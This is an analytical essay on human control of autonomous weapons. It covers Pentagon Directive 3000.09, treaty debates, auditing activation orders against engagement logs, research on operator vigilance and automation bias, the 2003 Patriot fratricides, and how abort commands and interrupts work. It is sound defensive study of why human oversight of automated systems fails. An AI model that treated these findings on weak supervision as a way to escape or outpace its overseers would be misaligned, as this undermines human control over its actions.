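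The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon and does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervising operator. It does require interfaces with clear procedures for deactivating system functions. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The directive does not explain how a drone without a radio link could meet that principle. Automatic shutdown might satisfy it if the drone could detect its own unintended behaviour.

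Most of the safeguards apply before the weapon is activated. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces may use it operationally. Before that second approval, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that someone will monitor for changes in its data, use and surroundings. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive this review.

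Some supervised defensive weapons need no such review, including those that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. The exemption gives an armed service a reason to describe a weapon as supervised. The service must still test the weapon, and department guidance must require a record of why the exemption applies. But the three officials do not examine whether the supervisor would have time to intervene.

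On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also ordered annual reviews, which put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Ten days later DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported on a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. If control comes largely from testing, a shorter test programme means less control, even if operators can still abort every weapon. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it appears that no new version had been made public by early December.

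American targeting doctrine may also be moving towards supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, described an unpublished revision of the doctrine that was approved in April and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing present ones.

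### Documents an auditor would need

If people exercise control before activation, an auditor needs documents that an engagement log does not normally contain. Test reports show how often the weapon made mistakes, under what conditions and with which software. The activation order shows who authorised the mission and within what limits. Intelligence reports from before the launch show whether those limits were reasonable, for instance whether the officer had grounds to expect five trucks in the area or 500. Training records show whether the officer understood the weapon.

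These documents are easier to produce than proof of a working interrupt, but they are also easier to alter afterwards. A state that kept the only copy of the activation order could enlarge the rectangle to include whatever the drone had hit. The control station could prevent this by filing a hash of the order with the treaty body before launch, which would extend Gubrud and Altmann's scheme.

### Comparing the log with the order

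The log remains useful because it can show whether the weapon kept to its limits. Suppose that the officer's drone transmits its data until impact and that an auditor compares the log with her order:

| Limit in the activation order | Entry in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software version 4.1, the version in the test report | Version 4.2 | Breach; the test results may not apply |
| Self-propelled howitzers only | Classified as a self-propelled howitzer, with images | Depends on what the images show |
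| Rectangle of 6 km by 4 km | Target 210 m inside the boundary, position error at most 30 m | Inside the limit |
| 13:30 to 14:15 | Target selected at 14:13:40, impact at 14:15:20 | Depends on what the time limit covers |
| One attack | One attack | Inside the limit |

The time entry is hard to assess because the order did not specify whether the drone had to select its target or finish the attack by 14:15. This would be resolved by Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to *complete* engagements within the intended time. The log should therefore contain an impact before 14:15:00, a termination or a new input from the operator. It contains none of these, so the drone broke the rule by 20 seconds. The auditor can establish this without knowing whether anyone could have stopped the drone.

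The target type is harder to check. The word "howitzer" in the log is the drone's own classification, and a drone that misclassified a truck as a howitzer would record the same word. The auditor needs the images or other raw sensor data to identify the target independently.

On this view, a single mistaken target does not prove that the officer lacked control. Singapore's delegate noted that the legal test is what users could expect, not whether they predicted perfectly, and the test report had warned of occasional errors. Logs from many attacks would be better evidence. If the tests implied that at most 2 attacks in 100 would hit the wrong kind of object, and the logs of 100 attacks show 9 such hits, something about the weapon or its surroundings has probably changed since the tests, because chance would produce that many less than once in 1,000 times. A commander who knew this and kept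 activating the weapon could no longer rely on the test report.

The comparison also requires the limits to stay fixed. The draft barred a weapon from substantially modifying its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Belgium worried that this human might be an employee of the manufacturer and wanted that person to be someone operating the system. Israel proposed prohibiting only modifications that would violate humanitarian law. Under that wording, a drone could lawfully extend its own search area in flight. The auditor would then have no fixed rectangle to compare with the log and would have to judge whether each extension was legal.

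A weapon may also stay within every limit and still not be under human control, because the limits were too loose. An order to attack "military vehicles" anywhere in a province for a month would be almost impossible to breach. An auditor can establish from the log that the weapon complied with the order, but needs the other documents to decide whether the order amounted to control.

### States that want control to continue

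Norway accepted that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but objected to a text implying that it always is, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Replying to Singapore, Norway's delegate denied that the Irish wording required constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

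Pakistan thought that the words "provided they determine" would let the determination replace control. A state could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had little or no ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A careful planning file can demonstrate care, but demonstrating capacity requires tests, link records and the log.

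Sri Lanka took a stricter position, calling the word "indirect" a legal loophole that could allow programming before the mission to replace real-time supervision. Its delegate wanted real-time control but acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

The United States partly addressed the worry that much time may pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. It also proposed that, "to the extent feasible", people should be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. It considered three other measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects and steps to limit civilian harm. It did not include the ability to intervene among these, and said that intervention is sometimes not feasible.

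The remaining disagreement is about missions in which the operator cannot reach the weapon and the facts have time to change. Norway's wording would seem to rule out such a mission if the law was likely to require a reassessment during it. The American wording would allow it if intervention was not feasible. Norway has the better case where the commander could have chosen a weapon with a working link, because the commander's choice then made intervention impossible. Where jamming would defeat any link, a shorter mission is probably the best substitute for intervention. A drone that must return or shut down after ten minutes has less time to encounter new circumstances than one that searches for 45.

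### Whether anyone can verify a target at activation

The duty to verify targets, in Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I, is another difficulty for the view that people exercise control before activation. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can fully meet this duty at activation if the weapon will choose its own targets from a category. According to Sari, the ICRC takes the opposite position, suggesting that the user must complete the verification before launch.

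The definition of a category is important here. The CCW chair explained on the final day that a particular formation identified by military personnel counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of objects from which the system selects does not. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction between a particular formation of enemy tanks and a model of tank. A commander can verify a known formation before launch, but Sari's argument concerns weapons that receive only the class.

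Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuation, which means identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. The duty to verify applies to that actual person or object, so it continues until that person or object has been identified.

The officer with the howitzer drone can do much of this before launch. She can study reports of enemy artillery in the rectangle, check the drone's error rates and conclude that howitzers are military objectives. But she cannot identify the howitzer that the drone will select at 14:13:40, or know who will be standing beside it. Sari points out that this also affects the rule against disproportionate attacks. Assessing proportionality requires a verified military target, so the officer cannot complete that assessment at launch either.

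This does not mean that a person must supervise the drone. Sari treats target selection as work divided between operator and machine, and he examines which elements of verification each performs. If the law allows the drone to perform the last element by matching what its sensors detect with the officer's target profile, the view that people exercise control before activation can be kept in a modified form, in which people do most of the verification in advance and the machine completes it. If the law reserves that element for a person, the weapon needs a working link and enough time for someone to use it. The ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Combined with Sari's claim about timing, that position would rule out most weapons that choose targets from a category, including some that the ICRC would permit.

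One possible reply to Sari relies on the word "feasible", which many states understand to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer who cannot contact her drone has arguably done everything feasible once she has checked all she can before launch. The reply is weaker if a remotely operated drone was available, because a person could then feasibly have looked at the howitzer before the attack.

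Another reply is to choose target categories in which almost any object would be a lawful target, as the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would require. Any self-propelled howitzer in an enemy artillery position, for example, is very likely to be a lawful target, so recognising one answers most of the legal question. But civilians may have gathered nearby since the launch. The officer can reduce that risk by choosing an empty area and a short mission, and her order and the intelligence behind it will show whether she did.

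## The view that operators are often too slow or too trusting to intervene

Limits set before activation can fail, for instance when a drone meets decoys that its testers never tried. The usual safeguard is an operator who supervises the weapon and has a working control to interrupt it. Many psychologists and engineers who study automated systems doubt that operators can do this reliably. They argue that a person who has watched a machine make correct decisions for weeks will often notice its mistake late, misread it or assume the machine is right.

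*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) sets out this view in detail. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked for more than 35 years on air defence weapons, chiefly the Patriot missile system. He concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy the rule.

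To stop a mistaken attack, an operator must notice that something may be wrong, understand what is happening, decide to overrule the weapon and then operate the control. A demonstration in which an instructor shouts "stop" and the operator presses a button tests only the last of these steps.

Simple reaction times are misleading for the same reason. People need roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that reaction time grows when several signals are possible. With *n* equally likely signals, each with its own correct response, the average is about *T* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*. With typical values of 0.2 seconds for *a* and 0.15 seconds for *b*, the average reaction time is 0.2 seconds for one light and 0.65 seconds for eight.

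Judging a target takes much longer because the operator cannot learn a response in advance. An operator who doubts that a radar track is a missile may have to compare its height and speed with those of known flights, query a transponder and call another unit. Each check can take several seconds, and the results may conflict.

### Noticing

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) reported an experiment in which servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. The men missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and between 25% and 28% in each later half-hour.

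Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance. Like supervisors of autonomous weapons, Mackworth's men mostly saw nothing of interest, but they had 24 signals an hour to look for, while a supervisor may wait months for a single mistake. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

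Designers can add an alarm, which Mackworth's dial did not have. An alarm works well for faults the software can detect, such as a broken radio link or an overheating gun, but badly for a misidentified target. If the software has classified an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, that error will not trigger the alarm, and the operator has to find it without a prompt.

People who have an alarm may also stop checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that monitored the gauges for them and announced anything that needed a response. It was usually right but failed to announce six events. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students who had it, even though both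 groups could see the same gauges.

### Understanding

An operator who notices something odd still has to work out what is happening. According to Hawley, people who have handed a task to a machine are slower to detect an abnormal situation and slower to resume control. Researchers have measured this delay many times in drivers of automated cars, but much less often in people who supervise weapons.

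In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway and at intervals prompted the driver to take over, with no emergency and no deadline. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

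The wide spread in drivers' response times probably carries over to weapon operators. A designer who allowed seven seconds because the median was six would have left the slowest driver nearly 19 seconds short. The times themselves do not carry over. The car alerted its drivers when they had to act, whereas a weapon's supervisor may have to notice the need without an alert. An ordinary road is also easier to interpret than symbols on a radar display. Other differences favour the weapon operator, who trains for the task and may need only one press to hold fire, while a driver has to steer and brake. People also respond faster in emergencies than when nothing is urgent.

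### Deciding and acting

An operator who understands the situation may still accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. In the flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the computer also recommended six actions that the gauges contradicted. The students followed these recommendations 65% of the time.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as friend or enemy by a symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases (about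 two-thirds in the larger of the two experiments), which made their decisions considerably less accurate.

Holbrook's participants were civilians relying on a brief memory, with nothing left on the screen to check. Deferring to the robot was partly reasonable, because they did not know it was guessing. A supervisor with live video of the target has better grounds for disagreeing with the weapon, but one who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" is in much the same position as the participants.

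Overtrust also varies between people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often trained crews make this error. It suggests, however, that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

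Time pressure also makes it harder for operators to intervene. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, distinguishes quick, habitual responses from deliberate reasoning, and says that training can speed up only the first, and only to a point. She acknowledges that the brain may not divide so neatly between the two. If the distinction is roughly right, drills could make an operator faster at holding fire on a familiar cue but no faster at judging whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

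Devitt concludes that people should do much of the deliberate reasoning beforehand. Commanders would rehearse fast engagements in slowed-down simulations and long, uneventful missions in sped-up ones. They would then record what the weapon may do in an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they can no longer decide for themselves. Although Devitt starts from the limits of operators, her conclusion is close to the view that people exercise control before activation.

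Operating the control is usually the quickest stage, although machine and link delays then add time. This stage can go wrong if the operator does not know what an order will do in the weapon's current mode. Not knowing this appears to have contributed to the death of an American pilot in Iraq in April 2003.

### The Patriot system before 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop. In automatic mode the crew only supervise, though they can halt an engagement before launch or abort a missile in flight.

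Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and other objects that its software can misclassify as missiles. Hawley's main criticism was that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement while leaving the rest to the machine.

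When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he set out the risks in an unpublished paper, and 12 years later a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

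### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment queried the object's identification transponder and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

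The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, put the time available at about one minute, longer than the seconds a gun crew has against an incoming missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol, and the transponder check seemed to confirm it. They did not work out in that minute that both indications were wrong.

The inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had covered generic threats but included little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

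The board of inquiry also identified several causes outside the crew's control:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so a descending aircraft could meet them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for an additional, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
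- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

It blamed the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions to aircrew as well.

The British summary names "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without full links to its battalion (see the last item in the list). The summary says that the crew launched the missile but not which mode the system was in, so a reader cannot tell whether someone approved the shot or merely did not stop it.

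The American investigation was more lenient. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and it disciplined nobody. The two inquiries' findings are compatible. A crew can follow its procedures and still have no real chance of catching the error, because it learned from those procedures to trust the display.

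### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley explained that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, and the air defence command centre also designated it as one. Seconds later the crew of another battery, nearer the front, detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was aimed at them. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The agreement should have reassured them less, because identical radars and software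 can make identical mistakes. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the battalion's tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, locked on to an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

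If Hawley is right, the director removed the last barrier to firing without realising it, and was neither slow nor inattentive. Standby gave him a chance to check again only if he remembered what "ready" would do in that mode. Recordings of his order and of each battery's settings would help decide between the two accounts.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after the launch. The board thought he had enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Hawley also doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

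The board concluded that operators had a real opportunity to intervene because the abort command worked and there was enough data. This reasoning leaves out the time a person needs to find the relevant data among everything else on the display, and to doubt a track that two batteries and the command centre had accepted.

### How a reliable system can mislead its crew

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" and confirmed that operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this design would suit heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

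These figures help to explain why the crews' trust was misplaced. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. A crew could have known that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still been wrong to assume that an object marked as a missile was almost certainly one. The rate per sortie is rough, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

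The incidents do not show how often supervisors fail, because inquiries investigate the aircraft that crews shot down, and there is no public count of the false tracks that crews recognised and rejected. Hawley wrote that specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automated systems much better than when or how often they will make them. His work is a good reason to doubt a general assurance that supervisors will intervene, but it cannot establish that an operator was unable to stop a particular attack.

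### USS Gettysburg

People can misjudge a target in similar ways even when they make the decision to fire. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting a carrier in the Red Sea when it fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to that carrier. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. One missile destroyed an aircraft after both crew members had ejected, and the other missed by one or two plane lengths.

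TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy investigation's finding that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The people on watch did not know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft was malfunctioning. The captain had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the error coming only when it was too late to prevent it.

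Although this engagement was not autonomous and the investigation held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot, it is relevant to supervision. A spoken order to cease fire is an interrupt, and it fails if nobody at the controls takes it in. In its explanation, quoted by Janes, the Navy cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may also need to be willing to object, even when the machine has usually been right.

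### Training, displays and workload

Defenders of supervision reply that armed forces can correct these problems by training people better and redesigning the equipment, and the evidence partly supports them.

After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added scenarios like those in Iraq. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In later operational tests, crews made the same kinds of errors, particularly when events did not follow the script.

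Experiments have produced similarly mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that people trained about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no better at noticing events that the computer failed to announce. Two people also did no better than one, so adding another supervisor may not help much. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of the aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more carefully, but some still missed errors.

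Better displays can also help. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 flight instructors in a simulator with an aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of them saw a continuously updated confidence estimate for the aid's advice. Those pilots had fewer stalls than the others and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

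Showing operators the machine's confidence helps only if that confidence falls when the machine is wrong. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence display might have reassured the Patriot crew. A list of the criteria would perhaps have been more useful, because an operator could have seen that a friendly aircraft coming in to land would meet them too. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, propose that a treaty should require designers to give operators understandable information about how the machine is processing its data and why it is about to act. Such explanations are less useful in a short engagement because operators need time to read them.

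Armed forces can also give each supervisor fewer weapons to watch. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation. Each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

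This is some of the best evidence on the question because it combines military personnel with a targeting task. But the participants were assigning missiles to targets and did not have to catch a machine's misidentification, so the result does not show that 12 is a safe number for every weapon. Very low workloads are also unsafe, as Mackworth's servicemen showed when they had only one dial to watch. A supervisor probably does best with enough work to stay attentive and enough spare time to investigate something odd.

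The remaining proposal is to make weapons slower by default. A weapon might wait ten seconds before firing or require approval whenever time permits. The British inquiry supports this, finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But keeping the launchers on standby in April 2003 was also a slower default, and it failed because it relied on people remembering the system's mode. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire after a launcher became ready.

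After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but its crews made no more launches either. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the restriction in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission.

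### When waiting costs lives

Missile defence is the strongest case against giving people more time to decide. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credited Patriot with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged and saving many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and agreed that none of the nine missiles killed anyone or damaged coalition forces. Patriot's two mistaken engagements killed three aircrew.

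A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that an apparent missile is really a friendly aircraft, *q* the probability that waiting would reveal this, and *F* the number of people aboard. If it is a real missile, let *d* be the probability that waiting lets it through, and *M* the number of people it would then kill. On average, waiting saves more lives than it loses if *pqF* > (1 − *p*)*dM*.

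In this example, *p* is 2 in 11, the proportion in Iraq, and the assumed values of *q*, *F* and *M* are 0.8, 2 and 20. If *d* is 0.1, waiting saves 0.29 lives on average but loses 1.64, so the crew should fire at once. If *d* is only 0.01, waiting loses 0.16 lives on average, so it is the better choice. For an airliner with 200 people on board, waiting saves 29 lives on average and is better at either value of *d*. The numbers other than *p* are invented, but they show that no single delay suits every engagement. A commander could reasonably require a longer wait near civilian air routes or while a missile is still far away.

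The value of *d* rises steeply when missiles are close or numerous. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left American sailors only seconds to decide. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepted that defence against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires nearly autonomous operation. In his view, people can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and operators who insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed.

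Amoroso and Tamburrini account for this in their proposed treaty. By default, people would choose each target. States could agree on exceptions for weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them, such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. For these, a supervisor who can veto an attack might be enough. The treaty would not allow a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

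In the fastest of these engagements, the veto may be of little practical use, so the crew has control mainly between engagements. An armed force that justifies automatic fire by saying people decide too slowly cannot easily claim, after a mistaken shot, that its supervisor had time to prevent it. It could claim this only if that engagement was much slower than the ones for which it needed the automatic mode. The Tornado engagement might qualify because the crew had a minute to act, but they would also have needed a reason to doubt their screen.

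## How an interrupt works and how much time it leaves

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A crew can use only part of such a minute to think, because radar data takes time to reach the screen and a stop command takes time to reach the weapon and take effect. The command must arrive before the last point at which the weapon can abort, which comes at a different stage for a gun, a guided missile and a diving drone.

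### From the operator's control to the weapon

An operator who wants to stop an attack needs a display that shows what the weapon is about to do. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status" and to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an American military standard for symbols on air defence displays, puts status markers on each track. EH means an automatic engagement is on hold, HF means hold fire, CF means cease fire and CE means cease engage. Either the operator or the system can impose a hold-fire or cease-fire status, so an auditor cannot tell from the marker alone whether a person intervened.

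The operator then has to use the right control. A dedicated switch works regardless of what is on the screen. A menu command may apply only to the track the operator has selected, and if that is the wrong track, the attack continues.

The weapon also has to distinguish genuine stop commands from forgeries, because an enemy who could forge them could disarm it. Digital systems usually do this by attaching a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results, which takes a few milliseconds. If the two ends hold different keys, the weapon will reject every genuine command. People who give orders by voice authenticate them with a coded challenge and reply, which takes seconds. The list of radio code words that the American services publish jointly includes a word for this, AUTHENTICATE (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025).

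Next, the command has to cross the communication link. Inside a ship, the link may be a cable, which an enemy cannot jam. A distant drone needs radio, often relayed by satellite. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to go up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so the operator's video is delayed by at least that long, and so is the command sent back. Satellites in low orbits, such as Starlink's, have much shorter delays. The link can also fail in only one direction. A drone may still receive commands after its video has stopped reaching the operator, so it can be worth sending an abort command even when the screen has frozen.

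The command then reaches the fire-control computer, which calculates where to aim and when to fire. If the same software selects targets and handles the stop command, one fault can disable both. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposed moving human override and automatic safety checks into a separate layer between a robot's planning software and its actions. In tests on simulated robots, unsafe actions continued in about 22% of cases when conditions changed during a task, compared with 100% without the layer. The tests didn't involve weapons and mostly measured the automatic checks. The results support separating the stop command from target selection, but they also suggest that a separate layer can miss many unsafe actions.

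Finally, the interrupt has to cause a physical change in the weapon or munition. A relay may cut the current that ignites the ammunition, a launcher may lock, a fuze may return to its safe position, or fins may turn a munition away. A message confirming that the computer received a hold command is therefore weaker evidence that the interrupt worked than a sensor reading from the firing circuit.

### Holding, cancelling, diverting and shutting down

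Interrupts differ in what they stop and in how late they can work:

| Interrupt | What it does | Last abort point |
|---|---|---|
| Holding fire | Prevents the weapon from firing, or from firing again, while it continues to track the target | The release of each round or missile |
| Cancelling a launch | Stops a launch sequence that has already begun | The first irreversible step, such as the ignition of the rocket motor |
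| Diverting or disarming in flight | Steers the munition away, destroys it or makes its warhead safe | When too little time or distance remains to do so |
| Shutting down | Disables the whole system | Depends on what is already in flight |

Shutting down a missile battery can be a poor way to stop one attack, because the battery can no longer defend anyone against the other missiles it is tracking. If an interceptor in flight still depends on the battery's radar, the operators may also lose their only means of steering or destroying it.

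Military vocabulary makes these distinctions easy to miss. The U.S. Marine Corps list defines ABORT as ending an attack before weapons release and CHECK FIRE as an immediate pause. Under CEASE FIRE, a unit must stop firing, but missiles already in flight continue to their targets. The same is true of CEASE ENGAGEMENT between aircraft. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, a U.S. Navy training text, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order that includes destroying missiles already in flight.

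An auditor who finds "cease fire" in a log therefore cannot assume that the operator was trying to stop a missile already in flight. Under the standard American meaning of the term, the calls to cease fire aboard USS Gettysburg would not have stopped one even if the crew had obeyed them. The log has to record both the words spoken and the command the equipment sent to the weapon.

### A gun, a missile battery and a loitering munition

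The current version of the Phalanx gun fires about 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If a hold-fire command takes half a second to work, the gun fires about 37 more rounds. Nobody can recall those rounds, but the command still prevents the rest of the burst. When a gun fires continuously, each round therefore has its own last abort point.

A short burst may be over before anyone can react. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to confuse missiles. The Phalanx gun aboard the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri a few kilometres away. To interrupt in time, someone aboard the Jarrett would probably have had to put the gun on hold before the chaff went up.

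A Patriot crew can still order the interceptor's destruction after launch, because Patriot's radar continues to send it commands. If the interceptor flies for 15 seconds, the crew can abort up to 15 seconds later than they could with a missile that accepts no commands. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director after the loss of the F/A-18 had this late interrupt in mind. However, if the track is a real missile, using the interrupt destroys the crew's defence against it.

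A communications link to a missile in flight may not let an operator interrupt the attack. *ATP 3-27.3*, a US Army manual on defence against long-range missiles, lists an "In-Flight Interceptor Communications System" as a component. Such a system could send updated target positions to an interceptor that cannot accept an order to break off. An auditor would have to check whether the list of valid commands includes such an order.

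Loitering munitions circle over an area until they have a target, then dive into it and explode. The American company AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function for its small Switchblade 300 that lets the operator call off an attack and choose another target. Israel Aerospace Industries says its larger Harop has a similar function. The Switchblade is a remotely operated weapon because a person chooses its target, but an autonomous munition could have the same function.

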